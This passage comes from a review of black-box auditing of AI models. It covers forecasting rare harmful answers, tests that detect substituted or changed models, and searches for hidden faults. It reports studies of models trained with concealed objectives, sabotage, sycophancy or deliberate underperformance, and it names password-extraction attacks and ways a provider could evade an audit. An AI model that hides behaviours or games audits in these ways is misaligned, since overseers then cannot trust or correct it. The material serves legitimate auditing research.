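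Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

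The main obstacle for an outside auditor is measuring the elicitation probabilities. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but requires token probabilities, and most commercial providers no longer return enough of them. The probability of one sentence is also only a proxy, since the model could give the same instructions in other words.

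The alternative is to ask each question many times and count the failures. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question, or 500 where too few questions had produced a failure. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. But at 100 answers per question, an auditor with 1,000 queries could test only ten questions, which is too few to pick out the riskiest ones.

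Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a specific sentence, and their forecasts closely matched the risk on held-out questions. However, they made the forecasts from 30% of their questions and checked them on the other 70%, so the deployment they forecast was only about twice the size of the test.

Forecasts also fail when the test contains no examples of the riskiest kind of question. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from WildChat and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

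In another experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts designed to extract the password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary attacks. A hidden trigger of the kind Srivastava describes is the extreme case, because inputs without the trigger give no sign of it, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

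Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and the training could teach the model to lower its scores without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies each from the original and retrained versions of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, and the retrained version in none.

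## Checking whether the served model has changed or been replaced

An audit's results apply only to the model that gave the answers, so the auditor needs to know whether the provider still serves that model. Checking this is often much less work than measuring the model's behaviour again, because the auditor only has to look for differences between two sets of answers, without knowing which answers are right.

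Suppose an update raises the chat model's rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 3%. The auditor would need about 3,800 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise directly, and a doctor would need about 380 hours to read all the answers. But the same update will probably also change the model's wording on harmless prompts, and a computer can compare wording. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a model further on computer code and detected the change from how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

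For the lender's model, one different decision on a resent application is enough to show a change. Resending 300 randomly chosen applications gives a 95% chance of catching an update that alters 1% of decisions. The chat model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the auditor needs a statistical test.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Suppose the auditor asks the chat model 50 times to pick a number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 in 30 of its answers. A month later it picks 7 in only 18 of 50. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can use a permutation test:

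1. Pool the 100 answers and shuffle them.
2. Split them into two sets of 50 and count the 7s in each.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often the counts differ by at least 12.

About 3% of shuffles produce a difference that large, and this share is the p-value. An auditor who flags a change whenever the p-value is below 5% has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The power depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. If the true rates are 60% and 36%, the power is about 60% with 50 answers per set and about 90% with 100.

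An auditor who runs such a test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a stricter threshold or one of the anytime-valid tests described earlier.

What the auditor can conclude depends on where the comparison answers come from.

| What the auditor holds | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Whether the service matches the published model | Nothing about the reference, but few leading models have public weights |
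| Earlier answers from the same service | Whether the service has changed since then | Whether it ran the advertised model in the first place |
| Neither, but access to another service that the auditor trusts | Whether the two services match now | Whether both have changed |

An auditor with none of these can only save answers now for a later comparison.

### When the auditor has the weights

Longer texts are harder to compare than numbers, because a chat model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

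average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

This measure is close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model. It grows when answers resemble others in their own set more than answers in the other set.

In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, the auditor sent 25 prompts and collected ten answers to each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that the provider can recognise its text later. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models against Meta's published weights and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. Some of these services differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model would.

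Comparing characters by position can also cause false alarms. If a service drops the space at the start of each answer, every later character moves by one place. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a service that did this. The MMD test flagged it in every trial before they restored the space and in 21% of trials afterward.

Their own test compares each served answer with many answers that the auditor generates from the weights:

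1. Send the service an ordinary user's question, once.
2. Generate 100 answers to the same question from the weights.
3. Score every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stood. The score is the average logarithm of these positions.
4. Record where the served answer's score falls among the 100 others, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

The auditor repeats this for 100 questions. If the service runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute's answers tend to bunch together, which a standard test of uniformity (Cramér–von Mises) detects. The auditor never repeats a question, so the provider is less likely to recognise the audit than with the MMD test, which repeats each prompt ten times. But scoring requires the reference model's token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD test needs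 only samples, so an auditor without the weights can also use it. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an AI agent's choice of tools.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. When the weights of three small models were reduced to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. When the weights of two of these models were reduced to 8 bits, both tests averaged less than 0.1, little better than the 0.05 expected by chance. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with the rank test averaging at least 0.86.

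### When the auditor has only earlier answers

For most commercial models, the auditor can't access the weights but can save answers and compare them with later ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this with few tokens by looking for prompts where a tiny change to the model has a large effect on its output. They call these prompts border inputs and their method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

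A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the scores of the two most likely tokens differ by g, the odds of picking the higher-scoring one over the other are exp(g/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises g by 0.01. The table shows how often the model picks the higher-scoring token when only these two are counted.

| Prompt | T = 1, before and after | T = 0.001, before and after |
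|---|---|---|
| Tied tokens (g rises from 0 to 0.01) | 50% → 50.2% | 50% → over 99.99% |
| Clear favourite (g rises from 2 to 2.01) | 88.1% → 88.2% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the auditor would need more than 600,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change on the tied prompt. At 0.001, a handful is enough, because the change turns an even choice between the tied tokens into a nearly certain one. A low temperature doesn't help with the other prompt, since the model picks the same token before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if they aren't.

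Rounding and small variations in how servers do the calculations make exact ties common enough to find, though they ought to be extremely rare. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services, depending on how hard they searched.

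The auditor then saves 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check takes 15 queries, three per input, and uses only the first token of each answer. If two first tokens are equally likely on an input, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so seeing this on one input is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would do this on all five inputs in only one of 1,024 checks on average. The actual test averages the differences between old and new answers over the five inputs.

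To compare costs, Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to nine open models, such as brief extra training or added noise in the weights. Their method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that used only the model's answers, a zero-temperature version of Gao and colleagues' test, did so 88% of the time and would cost $67 a year. The reported 30-fold saving comes from this comparison, which used small models with artificial changes, so the saving could be different for larger commercial models.

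They also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Another changelog entry may explain two more changes.

The method needs access that some providers don't give. An auditor can't use it as designed on models that reject or ignore the temperature setting, such as those mentioned earlier. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token the model produced.

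### When the auditor has neither

Many people use language models through relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial relays. An auditor without the model's weights or earlier answers can query the developer's own service and compare its answers with the relay's.

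The two services may use different system prompts and settings, so the auditor needs a comparison that these don't upset. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. Every good model knows the common facts, and on very obscure ones a model's guesses keep changing. In between, a model may give the same answer every time while other models give different ones. The answer can be wrong, because the auditor only checks whether the relay repeats it. The audit has three stages:

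1. Ask the official service for obscure numerical facts, query it again under varied settings, and keep the questions that it always answers the same way.
2. Ask these questions once more to see how often the official service disagrees with itself, and calculate a 99% upper bound on that rate.
3. Put the questions to the relay, and flag it if it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than the bound allows.

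For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method kept 224 questions, and the official service gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them. If that was 3 questions, the upper bound on the inconsistency rate is 4.4%, and the auditor would flag a relay with at least 16 mismatches (about 7%).

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models and detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier. The 16 tests on unchanged models and 28 later ones produced no false alarms, but with only 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6%. In 30 tests where they varied system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, their method raised no false alarms, while the MMD test raised 29.

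Field audits of six relay platforms flagged 7 of 28 services. Six of the seven advertised Claude models, which are expensive and therefore more profitable to replace. A separate comparison covered seven platforms that sold two Claude models at a low and a higher price. On average, about 16% of answers from the cheaper tiers disagreed with the official service, compared with 5% to 8% from the more expensive ones. Each audit cost at most $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

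An even cheaper test uses the biases models show when asked to choose at random. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask each service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. An audit takes 250 requests to the relay and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. For some models, however, even a small change of settings is enough to make the test wrongly report a substitution.

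### Allowing for honest differences and partial substitution

A dishonest provider may use the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute answers 10% of them, any difference in averages shrinks to a tenth, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many answers. In simulations, Fang and colleagues could detect partial substitution 95% of the time by asking their questions twice, but only if the substitute answered at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes using a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will need, then reusing the pilot's answers in the audit.

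Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which makes this harder. They choose their own temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add system prompts, usually without documenting it. The null hypothesis is therefore that the answers come from one of many legitimate configurations of the advertised model, which statisticians call a composite null.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two effects. A provider's settings tend to make all its answers slightly more or less predictable, while a substitute adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor needs the weights and one answer to each of 200 prompts. The audit works like this:

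1. Calculate the surprisal of every token in an answer, which is −ln of its probability under the advertised model. Then give the answer the score

   z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

2. Find the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero, and use it for the final scores. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
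4. Flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, generate answers from the weights under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, find the count that an honest audit would exceed at most 5% of the time, and use the highest of these counts.

Mei and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings. The main substitutes were the previous release of the Qwen model and a cheaper model from the Gemma family. In the table, the substitute gives 10% of the answers, and the last column shows the highest false-alarm rate on any honest service.

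| Test | Flag if more than | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests | False alarms, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 7 answers | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, long answers | 5 answers | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, short answers | 8 answers | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Gemma, long answers | 5 answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so the auditor can flag the service only if a large share of those 20 stand out. This is difficult when the answers are short and the substitute is closely related to the advertised model. Substitutes from unrelated model families were much easier to detect, with a power of at least 0.99 in every test.

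The false-alarm rates come from 26 services that appeared to run the model they advertised. The requests for an audit cost less than $0.16, and the computation takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank test and the MMD test on the same configurations, neither had any power to detect substitution on short answers. With thresholds high enough to accept every honest configuration, both tests also accepted the service when a substitute gave 10% of the answers. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, and their MMD test used only two answers per prompt. But a separate check on the Qwen model with ten answers per prompt, as in Gao and colleagues' original design, also failed to detect substitution, even when the substitute gave 25% of the answers.

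API-TAIL can also miss a substitute in one deployment that it detects in another. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the test never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. At 25% substitution, its power was 0.07. The substitute in the table was the same release from another provider, and there the power reached 0.93.

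The results also depend on which configurations the auditor accepts as legitimate. If the auditor had not accepted repetition penalties, the test on short answers would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the provider has promised its customers.

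The power figures assume that the provider sends randomly chosen requests to the substitute. A provider that uses the substitute only at busy times could pass an audit run at a quiet time, and one that recognises the auditor could answer all of the auditor's requests with the real model.

### What a detected change means for safety

A positive test shows that the answers have a different distribution, but it doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues say their test alone can't distinguish a replaced model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the service. Zhang and colleagues don't treat a mismatch as proof that a relay intended to deceive. The change can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

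The size of a change only weakly predicts its effect on quality. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of services on programming problems, the MMD between them explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Two bad services can have a large MMD between them because there are many ways to get a program wrong. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) concludes more generally that current monitoring is better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they do harm.

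Some changes are plainly harmful. Zhang and colleagues gave medical exam questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash through three relays, and its accuracy was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official service's to nearly twice as high, depending on the relay and the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 24 relay services failed an identity check with a tool called LLMmap. That figure may be too high, because Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap raised false alarms in 5 of 16 tests on unchanged models.

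A negative test does not prove that safety is unchanged. If an update made another 1% of the chat model's answers unsafe and changed nothing else, only about two of 200 answers would differ. A hidden trigger that none of the prompts contained would not affect any of the answers. Zhang and colleagues add that a service that passes may change later.

The auditor can use these tests to decide when to repeat a more expensive audit. If a test flags the chat model, the earlier estimate that 2% of its answers are unsafe may no longer apply, and the doctor needs to label a new sample. If frequent tests find nothing, the auditor can reasonably wait longer between samples but still has to take them.

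## Searching for faults nobody has named

An auditor measuring the chat model's rate of unsafe answers knows what to count before sending any questions, but one looking for unknown faults doesn't. The model might give bad advice to people who mention grapefruit, or agree with anyone who claims to be a nurse, and the auditor may not have thought of either possibility.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) calls this task behaviour discovery. An algorithm receives a query budget and a family of hypotheses, each about a behaviour the model might have, and returns the hypotheses that the model's answers support. This differs from most red teaming, which looks for individual failures rather than the kinds of question that cause them.

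### The cost of many hypotheses

Measuring many properties takes few extra queries if the auditor lists them in advance, because the same answers serve for all of them. By the union bound, estimating k rates to within e, with a chance of at most d that any estimate is further off, takes

m ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²)

One rate within 5 points at 95% confidence takes 738 queries, as before. A thousand rates take 2,120, and a million take 3,501.

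These figures apply to rates over the whole pool. If one of the thousand properties concerns a group that sends 2% of the questions, the same precision takes 2,120 questions from that group, or about 106,000 random ones if the auditor can't select its members directly.

The union bound limits the chance of even one false report. An auditor who can tolerate a few may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reports that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most

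(its rank × the accepted false discovery rate) / k

The auditor then reports that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. With 1,000 hypotheses and an accepted rate of 10%, the auditor can report 20 behaviours if the twentieth-smallest p-value is at most 0.002. To limit the chance of any false report to 5% using the union bound, the auditor could report only behaviours with p-values below 0.00005. The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

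### Confirming a suspicion with fresh queries

The formula fails when the auditor reads the answers before choosing what to test. Suppose the chat model answers 2% of questions unsafely, whatever the topic. The auditor collects 1,000 answers and looks through 1,000 possible topics, each covering 50 of the questions. On average, about 18 topics will contain at least four unsafe answers by chance, an apparent rate of 8% or more. An auditor who picks the topic with the highest apparent rate and tests it as if it had been the only candidate will almost certainly report a fault that doesn't exist.

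The remedy is to send new questions on the suspected topics. If the auditor sends 50 on each of the 18 and again requires four unsafe answers, an average of 0.3 flukes will remain. This takes another 900 answers, which a doctor would need 45 hours to read. Retesting also misses some real faults. A topic with a true unsafe rate of 8% has only a 57% chance of producing four unsafe answers in 50, so it passes both stages about a third of the time.

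An auditor can also set some answers aside at the start as a holdout set, search the rest for patterns, and check those patterns in the holdout set. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) counts the false reports such audits produce by keeping the descriptions of the inputs fixed and shuffling the errors among them, so that any pattern found afterwards is false. The holdout check reduced false reports for both search methods compared.

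A holdout loses its value if the auditor looks at it, revises the hypothesis and tests again on the same answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a way to reuse one safely, which is to let the auditor access it only through an algorithm that reveals little about it. Suppose the algorithm returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and the auditor tests ten hypotheses in turn, choosing each based on the earlier results. There is one possible first hypothesis, at most two possible second ones, at most four possible third ones, and so on, for a total of at most 1,023. A holdout of about 2,120 answers is therefore enough to measure whichever ten the auditor tests to within 5 percentage points.

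Confirmation removes false reports but doesn't find faults that the first search missed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when comparing a model's behaviour before and after a change, but its findings depend on the prompts in its collection, which may not reveal narrow differences or triggers that are too rare to sample.

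### An audit of 32 clinical models

To measure how well a search works, researchers can plant faults and see whether an auditor finds them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which covered 19,435 patients, and trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, with one planted flaw per copy:

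- *An under-predicted subgroup.* The copy subtracts 1 from the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) for patients with a certain combination of features. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- *A reversed risk factor.* The copy treats something that raises the risk, such as old age, as if it lowered it.
- *An implausible step.* The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

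OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code and get the audited model's predictions, but it had no access to patient records, and its prompt didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang finalized the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 72 runs count as 24 independent tests, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the script a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge.

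The language model also reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 (60%) failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. For steps and subgroups, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in the log-odds, but many reports described smaller effects or the treatment of one type of patient. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three classes.

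| Result of checking the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

On this reading, outright mistakes were fairly uncommon. But Liu and Yang chose the classes after the fact, and a hospital that received the reports would still have to sort through them. The order of the list helped when there was a serious flaw, since 68 of the 69 successful runs put that flaw first. It helped less on the clean models, where the language model still listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. In 11 runs, the program couldn't find the first listed problem in the model.

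Liu and Yang also asked the language model for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. It proposed 601 from the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Filtering the proposals against the training data raised the share to 33%, close to the 30% from an ordinary regression scan. An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, so testing whether a pattern is true of the world requires new patients, not just new queries.

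The language model described the models well. The formula it wrote to imitate each model explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in that model's log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a shorter formula that an analyst fitted. Seeing the weights made almost no difference. On the two clean neural networks, its formulas explained 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them.

This success doesn't carry over directly to an auditor with 1,000 yes-or-no answers, because queries were not scarce. The median run made only 12 calls to its tool, but each call could score as many invented patients as the computer could process in 60 seconds. The tool also returned each prediction as log-odds, so two patients who differ only by a year of age are enough to measure a step between those ages almost exactly. A regulator who sees only approvals and refusals would need about 66 applicants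 on each side of a step to have an 80% chance of noticing that approvals fall from 50% to 27%, and would first have to guess where the step was.

The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. Liu and Yang point out that their study therefore can't show what a language model would find if nobody told it what kind of flaw to expect.

### Language models with planted behaviours

Audits of language models come closer to that test, because the auditor usually knows only that something may be wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which three of four human teams found the concealed goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue. In another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

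People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the model with the concealed goal to an AI agent. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents had tools beyond an interface to the model, and Anthropic considers two of them key to winning, one that reads the model's internal activity and one that searches its training data. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

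Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not readily admit to when asked. One model, for instance, defers to users even when they are wrong, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

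| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, made little difference on another and slightly reduced it on the rest. This contrasts with Anthropic's earlier result, but the two studies used different models and agents. The way the models were trained affected success as much as the tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

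The best results may overstate what an outside auditor could do. The helper model was useful for three techniques: writing the start of the model's reply, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text with no chat format. All three work without access to the weights, but many commercial chat services don't allow them. The scoring was also generous because it did not penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. An agent that had to report only behaviours it could confirm would probably have done worse.

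Finding the right hypothesis was usually harder than checking it. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so in ordinary chat the agent could notice the behaviour only by claiming to work there, which it rarely thought to do. When a tool had two versions of this model write users' messages, both wrote as users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with the other. Tools can also distract the agent. With the red-teaming summaries, it identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60.

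Another approach trains a model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a small set of extra weights that makes such models report what they have learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 58.0% for the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' results. On a replica of the model from the 2025 exercise, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it, but the model never stated the goal behind them. The auditor needs access to the model's weights to attach the adapter.

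A search can also produce the right evidence and still miss the fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher given two hours classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they had little effect on averages over thousands of others, many of which showed milder misconduct. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The researcher also knew what kind of fault to look for, which made the task easier than an open search.

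### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours let researchers count what an auditor missed, but they may be easier or harder to find than the faults that ordinary training produces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unplanned behaviour instead, mostly using real conversations from WildChat:

1. Send the model tens of thousands of prompts and collect 30 answers to each.
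2. Have a language model read the answers and flag anything unexpected.
3. Have an agent propose a cause and test it in 5 to 15 experiments. Each one changes the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a separate judge decide how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. Two of the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the program didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

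The experiments use fresh answers, so they guard against the flukes described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues count a change in the prompt as having an effect only if it moves the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. With 30 answers before the change and 30 after, chance alone would produce a shift that large less than once in 7,000 comparisons. The agent's explanation of an effect is less certain than the effect itself, because a change to the prompt may alter several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these explanations as ground truth.

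An investigation costs only $1 to $2, but the search behind it requires hundreds of thousands of answers. An auditor with 1,000 queries could collect 30 answers each for only 33 prompts, and would do better to send each prompt once and repeat only those whose answers looked odd.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity help an agent predict the results of such experiments. None did, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Success at finding planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that a tool can find natural ones.

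### Testing for one suspected fault

Searching for a fault takes much less work when the auditor has a specific suspicion, even if the fault doesn't show in ordinary answers. Suppose the lender promises that its model no longer uses the applicant's sex and retrains it without that field. The regulator can't test this by changing the sex on an application, because the new model ignores the field. But the form may also ask about family relationships, and an answer of "husband" or "wife" reveals the applicant's sex.

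Mazhar and Galhotra's CAFÉ, mentioned in the first section, tests for this kind of leftover influence. The auditor declares which other features depend on the removed one and estimates those dependencies from data. For each test case, the auditor creates two versions with different values of the removed feature, adjusts the dependent features to match, and compares the model's scores. The average absolute difference between the scores measures the remaining influence. On census data, CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained after retraining without that feature, mostly through the feature for family relationships. Tests that changed only the removed feature found no influence.

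Mazhar and Galhotra also audited 120 models that retained some influence of a supposedly removed feature and 30 that retained none. CAFÉ classified all of them correctly. The full audit takes 6,240 to 31,200 queries because it also traces how the influence reaches the model. Skipping that step cuts the number of queries by 81% to 92% across all the features tested. To detect influence from one feature, the auditor needs one pair of inputs for each of the 240 test cases, which takes 480 queries, or 960 with two plausible versions of each input.

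A regulator with 1,000 queries has enough to do that, but CAFÉ needs the model's scores. A one-word decision would hide any influence too small to change it. The result also depends on the declared relationships between features. When Mazhar and Galhotra wrongly declared that a feature depended on the removed one, CAFÉ flagged 80% to 93% of the models that had no leftover influence. They have not yet adapted the method to text.

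Auditors may also suspect that a language model was trained on copyrighted documents or on the questions of a public benchmark, which would inflate its score. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, test for this contamination by asking the model to continue a document from a given point, once on its own and once after extracts from similar documents. The extracts tend to help the model predict the next token if the text is new to it, and to interfere if it has memorised the text. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one example, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 in a document from the training data, for a score of 0.85. In an unseen document, they helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

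The extracts change the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, and the rest give no information. An auditor who knew the informative positions in advance would need about a tenth as many queries as one who chose positions at random. Lau and colleagues approximate this by choosing positions where the document shares a sequence of words with the extracts, which cuts the number of queries to about a third. An audit of 100 documents at 16 positions each, with and without extracts, takes at most 3,200 queries. With 1,000 queries, an auditor could check 31 documents.

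On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen scored higher than an unseen one 95% of the time on average. For other methods that rely only on the model's text, the figure was 56% to 73%. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so part of the difference may reflect the age of the text rather than memorisation.

The method worked much less well on the five commercial models that Lau and colleagues tried, and none gave a clear result. Two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, so their scores were unreliable. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models scored similarly on text they had probably seen and on text from 2026. More capable models already predict familiar kinds of text well without help, so the extracts change few of their predictions. The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply,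 and some providers no longer allow this on their newer models.

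## What access beyond queries adds, and what auditors are granted

Many auditing methods stop working when a provider withholds token probabilities, ignores the temperature setting or won't let the auditor write the start of a reply. Others need the model's weights. Researchers and practising auditors disagree about how much of this extra access an audit needs.

### The case for more than queries

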